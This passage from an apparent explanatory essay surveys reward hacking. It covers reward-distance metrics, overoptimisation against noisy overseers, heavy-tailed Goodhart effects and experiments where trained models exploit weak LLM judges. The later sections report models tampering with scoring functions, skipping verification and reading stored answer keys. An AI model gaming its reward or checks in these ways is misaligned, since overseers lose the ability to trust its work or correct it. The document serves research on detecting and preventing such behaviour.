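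Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that EPIC doesn't limit the loss as a share of the gap between the best and the worst policy. A small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for this worst-case loss to be small. One version replaces each reward with the action's advantage under a fixed policy, divides each result by its overall size, and measures the distance between them. The distance is 0 only if both rewards rank all policies in the same order. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, this version correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

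For the three rewards in the table, halving the straight-line distance between the normalised advantages gives the same 0 and 0.34 as EPIC. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) puts unrelated rewards at about 0.5 on such a scale, but straight-line distances put them at 0.71. Estimates from samples can be much too high. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent rewards, on a scale where equivalent rewards should get 0 and opposite rewards 2. The estimates still put the candidates in the right order, so a builder should rely on the order rather than the numbers.

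Neither distance shows which of two rewards is right, so the builder still needs a trusted standard, such as a few hundred decisions that the owner has judged very carefully.

A builder also cannot expect to find a reward that is slightly wrong but always safe to optimise. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues describe a robot that can clean three equally important rooms. A reward that counts only the attic is unsafe, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom never scores one clean room above two, but it is still unsafe if the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 under this reward, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 40% of the time scores 0.4. Yet the second policy cleans 1.4 rooms on average and the first only 0.5.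 They prove that if all random policies are possible and neither reward is constant, either the two rewards rank every policy alike, or some change of policy improves one and worsens the other. In practice, the risk depends on whether training will find such a change.

### What optimisation does to errors

Training selects for actions with high judged differences, and a difference can be high because the action is good or because the overseer overestimates it. Suppose five drafts of an email are worth $3, $2, $1, $0 and -$1 more than the reference, and the overseer's errors are -$1, $0, +$3, -$2 and $0. The errors average zero, but the overseer gives the highest value, $4, to the third draft, which has the largest overestimate and is worth only $1 more than the reference.

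A longer search makes this worse. Let the true worth of the drafts vary with a standard deviation of $1 around the reference, and let the overseer's errors be independent and normally distributed. On average, the draft with the highest judged value then has these values:

| Drafts compared | Judged value, errors of $1 | True value, errors of $1 | Judged value, errors of $3 | True value, errors of $3 |
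|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.18 | $1.09 | $4.87 | $0.49 |
| 100 | $3.55 | $1.77 | $7.93 | $0.79 |
| 1,000 | $4.58 | $2.29 | $10.25 | $1.02 |

On average, the true value is the judged value multiplied by a fraction: the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. With errors of $3, the fraction is 1/10, so nine-tenths of the apparent gain is overestimate. The look-back check used a coin toss to choose suppliers for the same reason. If the assistant had chosen them, even an unbiased overseer would have seemed too optimistic.

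In this model the true value still rises with more searching. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that in practice it can fall. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The score from the small model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose and then declined. When they sampled n answers and kept the best, the true score followed

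d(α - βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. This peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned hardly anything.

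Gains grow slowly with more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a judge of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows with the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%. The formula fitted their results closely, but for the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. This implies that K should grow only with log M.

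Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that limiting the KL divergence works only if extreme errors are rare enough. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the overseer would value some absurd email at $1 million, and the assistant learns to send such emails once in 10,000 times. This adds $100 to its average reward, though its other emails are no better than before. If the starting policy exceeds a judged value of t with probability 1/t², which is heavy-tailed, the change produces a KL divergence of only about 0.002. If that probability is e^-t, which is light-tailed, the divergence is about 100, and a KL penalty would prevent the change.

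Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper bound, weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. The two open reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are independent of the true value. A reward in dollars carries an extra risk. If the overseer's errors grow with the stakes, and the stakes vary by a factor of a million, the errors will also vary enormously. Bounding the reward prevents this. For the assistant, a natural bound is the overseer's earlier estimate of the stakes, so that no choice of envelopes can earn $1 million.

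### How agents exploit model judges

Experiments in 2026 measured this effect with language models as judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the average bias. A builder therefore has to watch the bias during training, even if it starts small.

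Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and science questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the share of criteria met, weighted by importance, was the reward. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and asked three stronger models about them. The table shows how often all three disagreed with the judge:

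| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the model's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its reward kept rising. Most of the judge's mistakes consisted of marking a criterion as met when the answer covered only one of two required points or was merely on the right topic.

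Even with the strong judge, models that graded by the list preferred the trained model, while models that graded without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, because the lists mostly rewarded the presence of content. The problem here was the criteria, which the judge applied fairly well. Similarly, if the assistant's overseer rewards every useful fact in an email, the assistant will probably write long emails.

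A builder can check during training whether the policy is learning the training judge's mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading new test answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. The builder tracks the gap between the two judges' scores, as well as the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. A growing gap suggests that the policy is learning those mistakes, while a constant gap may just mean that one judge gives higher scores.

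A builder can predict which mistake an agent will exploit first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often the untrained policy produced each kind of worthless answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the agent first exploited the kind with the highest product. Predictions based on the judge's error rate alone were right in only 6. Suppose the assistant's overseer accepts one kind of bad email 90% of the time and another kind 30% of the time. If the untrained assistant writes the first in 0.1% of cases and the second in 1%, the products are 0.0009 and 0.003, so the builder should start by correcting how the overseer judges the second kind.

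These predictions come from an artificial setting, because Lyu and colleagues had to teach the policy the worthless answers beforehand. When they didn't, they saw no exploitation within 300 training steps. Exploitation also occurred only on hard questions, where an accepted worthless answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward and so gets a large advantage. The product also predicts only the start of exploitation, since in some runs another kind of worthless answer later took over.

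Published rates of "reward hacking" often measure something other than how often agents exploit a learned reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the function that scores the task. The models took the shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining such figures with rates at which agents exploit a learned reward. A model that never tampers with the scoring function may still learn to write emails that its judge overrates.

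### What the overseer never sees

These tests can miss a fault that the overseer cannot see. An overseer who sees only the letters will judge the customer letter that the assistant copied from somebody else's website equal to an equally good one that it wrote itself. The judged difference is zero in either order, so it passes the swap check, adds nothing to the sum around a loop and stays zero whichever yardstick is used. The EPIC distance between this overseer's reward and that of another overseer with the same blind spot is also zero. Judging the letters in hindsight helps only if the real author complains.

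Christiano calls this the informed oversight problem. The overseer has to know what the agent knows about an action, including how the agent produced it. Seeing everything the agent sees isn't enough. For example, an overseer who watches every bit a security program sends over a network may not know that one harmless-looking sequence will let an intruder in.

Reading the agent's reasoning can reveal some shortcuts that its answers don't. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes agents that found stored results from earlier evaluations and read the correct answers there. Their answers looked excellent, but one agent's recorded reasoning openly mentioned the answer key. Thaman found an explicit rationale in the written reasoning of 72% of the episodes in which models took shortcuts, but not in the other 28%.

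Rewarding only actions that the overseer understands would again rule out the handwritten notes, and asking the assistant for an explanation would give it another chance to mislead.

In a discussion of the problem, one commenter pointed out that a search for bad intentions may find nothing, because an innocent line of thought can accidentally trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. Another participant suggested saving copies of the model throughout training, so that the overseer can find the last acceptable version and retrain from there. The overseer must still be able to recognise the flaw in at least one of the later versions, and the participant didn't know how to ensure that, calling it an open question.
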